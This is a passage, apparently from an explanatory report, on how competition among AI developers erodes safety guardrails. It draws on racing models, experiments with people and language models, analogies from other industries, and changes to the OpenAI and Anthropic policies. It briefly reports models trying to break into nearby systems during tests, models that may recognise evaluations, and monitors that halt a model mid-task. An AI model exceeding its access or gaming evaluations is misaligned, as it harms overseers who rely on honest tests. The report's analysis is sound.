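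A firm that is slightly ahead can stay at the threshold until its rival catches up. Doing this for a year avoids a 10% hazard, but the firm gives up half a year of development that would have raised its profits by about 15%, so it races too. If both firms pace, the rival also gives up half a year of development, which spares the firm a loss of about 10% and reduces the net cost of pacing to about 5%.

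A leader will hold back even against a rival that always races if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year in this example. Fudenberg and Koh therefore found three regions:

| Hazard rate in the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| From 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing |

In the middle region, the firms face a coordination problem, because each would pace or race depending on which it expected the other to do. Faster progress on safety helps because it leaves less to gain from racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%.

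The finding that danger can restrain firms depends on several conditions. One is that the firms are not already too far above the safety threshold, because to get back to safety they would have to pause, losing growth while the danger continued. In the example with a 10% hazard, two firms level with each other would pause if safety could catch up within about 4.3 years, but would race if it would take longer.

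Firms may also race when the danger is far too high for everyone else. In the example, they race at a hazard of 4% a year, which means about a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If the firms also cared about the harm to other people, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

Unlike developers of opaque systems, the firms in the model also know the hazard rate. If two companies believed the hazard was 3% a year when it was really 20%, they would race even though knowing the true rate would have restrained them. Better evidence about danger could therefore slow a race even if no government acted on it.

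### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a company's internal models and its released ones as a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. A rival can see the capability only at deployment. If both firms have agreed to pace, a firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race in secret for the whole lag. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, it gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot take away the lead.

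In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Under the rates used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that if the hazard is 6% a year, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 17 months. At 5.5%, the limit is about eight and a half months. Pacing cannot last at all below 5%, and it can last with any lag above 15%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who follows a company's internal research could shorten the lag.

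Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a leader that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. In the newer model, a firm with information about its rival can slow down, see whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. The assumption that firms can respond to each other seems more realistic, since AI companies release new models every few months and follow each other's releases closely. However, a company close to a decisive final step might behave more like a team with only one choice left.

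If firms do not trust each other, being able to see a rival stop may not be enough. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop developing permanently. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. If they find out too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

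They then allowed each firm to suspect that its rival was a "crazy type" that would never stop. In a version where two rational firms would otherwise both prefer to stop immediately, enough suspicion makes them race until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, because it can lead each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops at the start. Very fast detection removes this problem.

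### When the size of a disaster makes no difference

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a disaster that would be terrible for everyone will not stop the race when a firm or country would suffer the same disaster whether it or its rival deployed the AI. Some people hope such fear will stop the race, as fear of retaliation has helped to deter nuclear war.

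Suppose two rivals are close to deploying an AGI worth V, the winner takes all of its value, and deploying it costs 10. There is a 50% chance that it causes a disaster costing each of them 100. Their expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: 0.5V − 50 − 10
- Letting the rival deploy first: −50

The expected loss of 50 from the disaster appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above 20, but it has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. If V is between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each rival rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster would cost 200 instead of 100, the upper end of the region rises to 220 and the lower end stays at 20, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without discouraging deployment.

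The problem gets worse when each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, each side has an extra incentive to deploy first, because it expects 10 fewer units of harm than if its rival does. If the disaster would do 200 units of harm, the difference is 20. So the people most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest motive to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Anthropic's argument that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier is open to this objection, although a company could lead in research without being the first to deploy.

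Tan's result depends on comparing deployment with waiting at one moment, when the rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster. He assumes that longer safety research makes an AGI safer, but a firm that waits does not persuade its rival to wait, so it gains no extra time for that research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can lead to the other's. Tan makes a similar distinction between his model, which covers a race already under way, and the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied, which covers the choice before a race begins. In that dilemma, restraint is stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first.

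A shared danger therefore restrains a firm only if the firm can reduce it. Two companies that watch each other over several years may be able to do that together, but a company probably can't if it expects its rival to deploy tomorrow whatever the company itself does.

### The prize and the external cost

A company might race because it wants to win a prize or because other people bear much of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes to racing. His model has three labs going through what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

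Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower lab knows more about how to make its models safe when it reaches each level of capability. But it also stays longer at each level, which has its own dangers.

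A lab that finishes a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives its profits sooner, which is worth 0.25% with Gan's discount rate, and it improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth 2.5%. Its total gain is 2.75%. The extra speed endangers all three labs, but the lab counts only the danger to itself, a third of the total. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total danger by about three times as much:

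3 × 2.75 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

(Gan measures total danger as the hazard rate added up over the whole period.)

A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would change both parts of the calculation. One of the labs would win the prize however fast they all went, so the group would gain only 0.25% by finishing a month earlier. The group would also count the danger to all three labs, so it would accept a month's delay to reduce the danger by 0.25 points. The table shows what the labs would do in each case, including two in which Gan removes only one of the causes of racing. The 37-month figure comes from applying his formula for arrival dates.

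| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count only the danger to themselves, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
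| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If Gan removes the external cost first, the contest accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%. The two causes strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take much larger risks for the same prize.

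Gan took his assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model therefore estimates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule if the scenario were right, and does not predict an 18-month race. When he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the external cost becomes the larger cause.

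The common rule in the model is also extreme, because labs would almost stop capability research and people would wait more than four years longer for the most advanced AI. Gan leaves customer revenue and public benefits out of his calculation, so the 69 months is the pace that suits the labs' final payoffs, not the best pace for society. The rule that allows only 12 months of delay is easier to imagine but still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

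In Gan's model, labs partly cancel out improvements in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because development is now less dangerous, labs increase their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

More labs make the race faster in this model too. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95%, with an 81% chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab added its own danger, the labs might slow down as their number grew, but the total danger would still rise in the cases he calculated.

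Gan also describes a race that does not weaken safety. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others and endanger them all equally. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Today's releases of model weights are far from this, because companies release weights after a delay and keep much of their research private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings, and people who would use an open model to attack others.

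### Which assumptions matter

The formal models describe different ways guardrails can weaken. In some, companies spend less on safety or take fewer precautions, which corresponds to lowering or skipping a guardrail. In others, companies do as much safety work as before, but that work is no longer enough because their AI systems have become more capable.

| Model | What the firms choose | How racing raises the danger | When it does not |
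|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level, once | The leader gives up precautions to stay ahead | The lead is at least as large as the enmity |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Firms move resources from safety to speed | The pressure is weaker with fewer firms |
| Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) | A speed, at every moment | Capabilities rise above what society can handle | The hazard is high enough and the firms expect each other to pace |
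| Gan | A fixed share of computing power for capability research | Labs have less time to learn about safety | Every lab publishes its findings at once, or a common rule binds them all |

Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's results depend on safety reducing speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 without tempting its rival to undercut it. If it reduced speed by 0.4 units or less, the leader could choose complete safety. So competition should put the most pressure on guardrails that cause delays, such as months of testing before a release. It should put much less pressure on an automated monitor that runs while a model works, unless the monitor is expensive or makes the model less useful. Competition may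 even lead a company to strengthen a guardrail if customers will pay for a safer product.

Making guardrails less burdensome would do less to solve the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe, since safety work does not slow firms down in their model. It would help if it sped up safety research. Gan's labs likewise spend the same share on safety whether or not they race. In both models, the case for slowing down assumes that people will learn how to make AI safer if they have more time. When Gan removes this learning, neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development, because a slower pace would only add months of exposure to danger. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment challenges the same assumption. If developers learn about safety mainly by building and using stronger models, slowing the development of those models would also slow progress on safety.

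In all the models where rivals show restraint, that restraint also depends on a disaster ending every firm's profits. Most of the harm that AI has done so far has fallen on people outside the firms, and the developers can go on selling their systems. A firm that cares only about profit would count almost none of this harm as a hazard to itself, and by Fudenberg and Koh's calculation, two such firms would race.

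## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

The formal models assume that firms pursue their own interests without mistakes, but real people may behave differently. Nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer competitors to see whether guardrails last longer, so researchers have put people, and later language models, into simplified races. Economists have also studied industries where some firms face more competition than others and there are records of how careful or safe their work is.

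### A race between pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

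Unsafe development also paid slightly more in each round. But at the end of the race, a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen it half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

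These rules make it tempting to be slightly less safe than a rival. If a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one chooses unsafe just once, she wins the whole prize, and her expected earnings rise to about 103 points with a 60% maximum risk, or 99 with a 90% maximum. But if both always choose unsafe, they tie again, and each expects about 27 points with a 60% maximum, or 7 with a 90% maximum.

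Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publicly recording them before collecting the data. They predicted that people would choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than 60%. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time, and their attitude to risk made no significant difference.

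Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose unsafe 64% of the time, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Once Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

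The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In the table of main results, each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of choosing the unsafe option. The last column converts it into a probability for a player who would otherwise choose that option half the time.

| Situation | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of choosing unsafe |
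|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| The player is one step behind | 0.296 | 0.048 | 57% |
| The same, without adjusting for the player's first choice | 0.238 | 0.113 | 56% |
| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |

People chose unsafe more often after their rival had, which is the study's clearest pattern. The evidence is weaker for the finding that gave the study its title, that falling behind made people less safe. The p-value for this effect is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05 in one version of the analysis and well above it in another. The effect also applies only when both players had just chosen safe. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead. Domingos and Han also estimated a single effect of position across all situations,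 which was small and not statistically significant.

Even the rival's choice may have less effect than it appears to. If both players in a pair like taking risks, each will often choose unsafe after the other does, even though neither is reacting to the other. Domingos and Han also ran a preplanned analysis that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose unsafe than others. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last choice fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for being behind was 0.286 (p = 0.064). Both patterns are plausible but need a new experiment designed to test them.

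That experiment should also include people who have no rival. Everyone in this one competed under the same rules, so it cannot show that competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, which leaves out harm to other people. That harm may be one of the main reasons to worry about a race between AI companies.

### Language models in the same race

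Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a group that included Domingos and Han, later gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They had each model play against copies of itself and compared the results with those of 340 of the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

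GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option at almost the same average rate as people, but it made its choices differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each population's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the program's predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 51%, close to that for people, even though it chose the unsafe option less than half as often as they did.

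Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, close to the theoretical predictions of 99% and 2%. People chose unsafe 64% of the time at the lower risk and 56% at the higher, so they reacted to the risk far less than the theory predicted.

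It is unclear how much the models were responding to the race. Pham and colleagues also told some models what sort of executive was running their company. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The equivalent measure for people was their attitude to risk before the game, which had almost no connection with how they played.

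Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report quiz results for the seven models they compared with people, and those models may have done better.

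The study also included races with three, four and five players, but adding players changed the payoffs too, so the results neither support the theoretical claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous nor count much against it. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Language models are cheaper to recruit than people, but this study gives little reason to think they can stand in for the people who run AI companies.

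### The race to publish protein structures

Scientists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein get most of the credit if they publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects the quality of the scientists' work, using a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how closely each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein did not have to judge quality by reputation or citation counts.

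Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, and treated this prediction as the structure's scientific potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

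Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins were simply harder to work on. Adjusting for each structure's size and complexity reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. They also compared competitive teams with publicly funded groups whose mission was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups had less reason to race, and they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but the competitive teams did noticeably worse on high-potential ones. Hill and Stein estimate from this comparison that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by more than four months.

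They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition each one imagined facing. Those who imagined more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People fear AI companies will do something similar with safety tests, although survey answers are weaker evidence than the archive's records of real projects.

Other teams later produced better structures of the same proteins, which eventually recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a completely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The benefit was that the first version of an important structure became available sooner. An AI company that rushes a release can also improve the next version, but the first may already have caused people losses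 they can't recover.

### Lenient vehicle inspections

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage may earn much more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test.

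*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a facility's pass rate rose by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on how the study adjusted for differences in the cars and neighbourhoods. Only 7% of cars failed, so even at the low end of the range, one more competitor nearby meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed would pass.

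Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, so they had to rule out innocent explanations. For example, garages close together might learn from one another how to repair cars better. But some facilities tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The most revealing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which come back only after the car has been driven for a while. New York allowed cars from 2000 or earlier to be tested with two indicators missing, but newer cars with only one, which made cheating harder with newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect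 on the rate for newer cars.

Competition had the largest effect on new garages, where each nearby competitor raised the pass rate about four times as much as at established ones. Bennett and colleagues suggest that new garages were desperate for customers, since 40% of them closed within a year. This is a reason to watch AI companies that are trying to enter the market as well as the leaders.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every facility, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This enforcement did not eliminate the effect of competition on older cars. Making the test harder to cheat seems to have worked better, at least for newer cars.

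### Airline safety after deregulation

When the United States stopped controlling air fares and the entry of new airlines in 1978, many people expected competition to make flying more dangerous. As Rose later recounted, they worried that American airlines had been safe because the government protected them from price competition.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. Competition that lowers profits might therefore also lower safety. The correlation does not prove that low profits caused the accidents, since bad management could cause both.

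But flying kept getting safer. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that the rate of deaths had clearly declined since deregulation. The rate had already been falling for years, so the question is whether deregulation slowed the decline. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* reports that Rose found accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to the earlier trend or slightly below it. These figures show no sign that competition made flying more dangerous overall.

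BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than their target. For every 10% that results differed from the target in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can reach it with a few small savings on safety, while an airline far below it cannot. If AI companies behave similarly, the pressure on guardrails might be greatest when a company is close to beating a rival or meeting a launch date, rather than when it is losing badly.

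The government had deregulated fares and entry, but as the Cato Institute notes, federal safety standards were as strict as before. The airlines' record is therefore evidence that companies can compete hard on price without becoming less safe when a regulator sets a minimum standard. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have done without one.

### Customers, liability and regulation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield explain why competition is more dangerous in some industries than in others. Companies usually have three incentives to make their products safe: customers may refuse to buy unsafe ones, courts may make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators may require a minimum level of safety. Askell and her co-authors argue that if these incentives are too weak, competition can lead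 AI companies to invest too little in safety. The three industries differ on all three incentives.

| Industry | Do customers reward safety or quality? | Does the firm pay for the harm? | Is there an enforced minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Only partly, since most of the credit goes to whoever is first | No, later researchers pay to redo the work | Only loosely, through peer review |
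| Vehicle inspections | No, drivers want their cars to pass | Rarely, since the harm falls on people who breathe the air | Yes, but garages could get round it with older cars |
| Airlines | Yes, though passengers cannot inspect an aircraft | Largely, through lawsuits, lost aircraft and lost business | Yes, and it stayed in force after deregulation |

Frontier AI companies have some reason to satisfy customers who care about safety. A business will stop paying for a coding agent that deletes its files. But customers can punish only the failures they notice, and they may prefer a less safe product. Users liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, much as drivers like a lenient vehicle inspector, and a model that refuses fewer requests is often more convenient. People who never use a product, such as patients whose hospital is attacked with it, can't take their business elsewhere.

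Liability is a stronger incentive when a victim can identify who caused the harm, as Hugging Face could, than when criminals attack a clinic with one of several open models. Even when the cause is obvious, liability gives companies too little reason to prevent very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion.

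Frontier AI differs most from aviation in the minimum safety standards that regulators require. Neither the United States nor Europe required a safety check before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and companies can rewrite their own safety policies when a rival gets ahead.

A legal minimum for AI would also have to rely on tests that are hard to cheat. New York's experience with older cars shows how competition can weaken a rule that looks strict on paper, and AI models that recognise tests could weaken such a rule further. It also matters who chooses the inspector, since drivers in New York could take their business to a more lenient garage. AI developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models and on what terms, as Anthropic did with METR's review. If evaluators had to compete for developers' business, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages did.

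## What has happened to guardrails at AI companies

Evidence about guardrails at AI companies comes from their published safety policies, leaks, incident reports and departing staff. Companies have lowered or skipped some guardrails, and others are no longer adequate for their more capable models. Companies have cited competition as a reason in only a few cases, though it may have contributed to more.

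### OpenAI's limits on release

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff rated a model's risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and rated it again after adding safeguards. The company could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in a February update for an AI summit in Paris.

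Two months later OpenAI replaced the rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model could do without safeguards. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may release either kind of model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises on whether they do, and the company's leaders decide.

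Suppose safeguards block most but not all attempts to use a model for cyberattacks. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release the model if staff decided that, even with the safeguards, it still fitted the description of a high risk. Under the new version, staff decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, without a fixed level to compare it with.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the update introduced "stronger requirements", and staff do now have to list the ways a model could cause severe harm and report how well the safeguards work against each. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, even though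 medium had been the highest rating at which it could release a model. OpenAI lowered this guardrail by replacing a limit that outsiders could hold it to with its own judgement, even if its staff make that judgement strictly.

The new version also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI must test for. Fortune (2025) reported that checking whether a model could spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that the company could deal with the problem better through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

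### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI wrote that this last condition was "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

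The clause has a sensible basis, because if criminals can already plan an attack with a careless company's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help. But the clause also lets the least careful company set the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 55%, as long as it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If every other developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could bring all of them down to just above its own level.

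OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained the release of GPT-6 Astra. But rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This judgement does not have to meet the clause's conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the rival.

### How OpenAI released a model rated "Critical"

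The 2025 rules require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard", which the document leaves for later. They do not forbid the model's release. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating, the highest level, for the hacking abilities of its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the work that did. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)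 confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI gave several reasons for its conclusion. In tests using prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, where models had the chance to break into nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that could stop the model mid-task.

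These are real improvements, but 91.5% is not very reassuring by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can block an account that keeps trying. The company had to judge whether all of this was enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rule, because OpenAI no longer publishes a rating of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

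Astra is mainly a case of a model becoming too capable for a guardrail. The critique of the 2025 framework described the threshold for a Critical cyber rating as sounding "extremely high", and Astra reached it less than 17 months later. OpenAI's account of the release does not mention pressure from rivals, but at a briefing in August, Pachocki spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

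### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safety measures each would require. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The promise did not depend on other companies pausing too.

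Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed it would no longer commit to pausing training or delaying releases when its safety measures did not keep up with its models. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by GovAI, call the revision the most significant in the policy's history.

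Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation in its announcement, saying that after more than two years with the policy it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a published roadmap of safety work, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. TIME reported in February that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which keeps the same overall structure.

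A company gives up some control over what it does next when it promises to pause, but not when it promises to publish a risk report, although what reviewers find may embarrass it. Outside reviewers can be tough. In its October review, METR called Anthropic's case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate. But the new policy mostly lets Anthropic decide what to do about such a finding.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially was more honest than breaking them quietly later. He also said Anthropic may already have been making these decisions by its own judgement. If so, the new text changed less in practice than it seemed to.

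Anthropic clearly lowered this guardrail and cited competition as a reason. Its explanation matches what Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts for a firm that expects its rival to race regardless of what the firm does.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

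OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. In its framework, published the same month, it similarly explained that it was releasing better models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that worked for "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional slower investigations by experts. Automated tests can check a lot quickly, but only what somebody has thought to measure. Ten days after OpenAI published the framework, its sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was wrong.

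Companies also published some safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. OpenAI released o3-pro without a separate system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. The model is a version of o3 that uses more computing power on each answer. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, objected that a system card is supposed to cover the whole system, not just the model inside it. He thought that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should have said so. For a similar version of GPT-5, OpenAI did explain that it had not repeated the tests because results from the standard version were "strong proxies".

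That reasoning is acceptable if extra computing power changes a model's abilities only slightly, but somebody would have to test whether it does. A late report is a problem because nobody outside the company can use it to object before the release.

OpenAI weakened one guardrail by shortening its tests, and companies skipped another by releasing models without the usual documents. The Financial Times' sources blamed the shorter tests on pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. Though the sources were anonymous, there were eight of them, and OpenAI did not deny that the tests had become shorter, only that they had become worse.

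### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in

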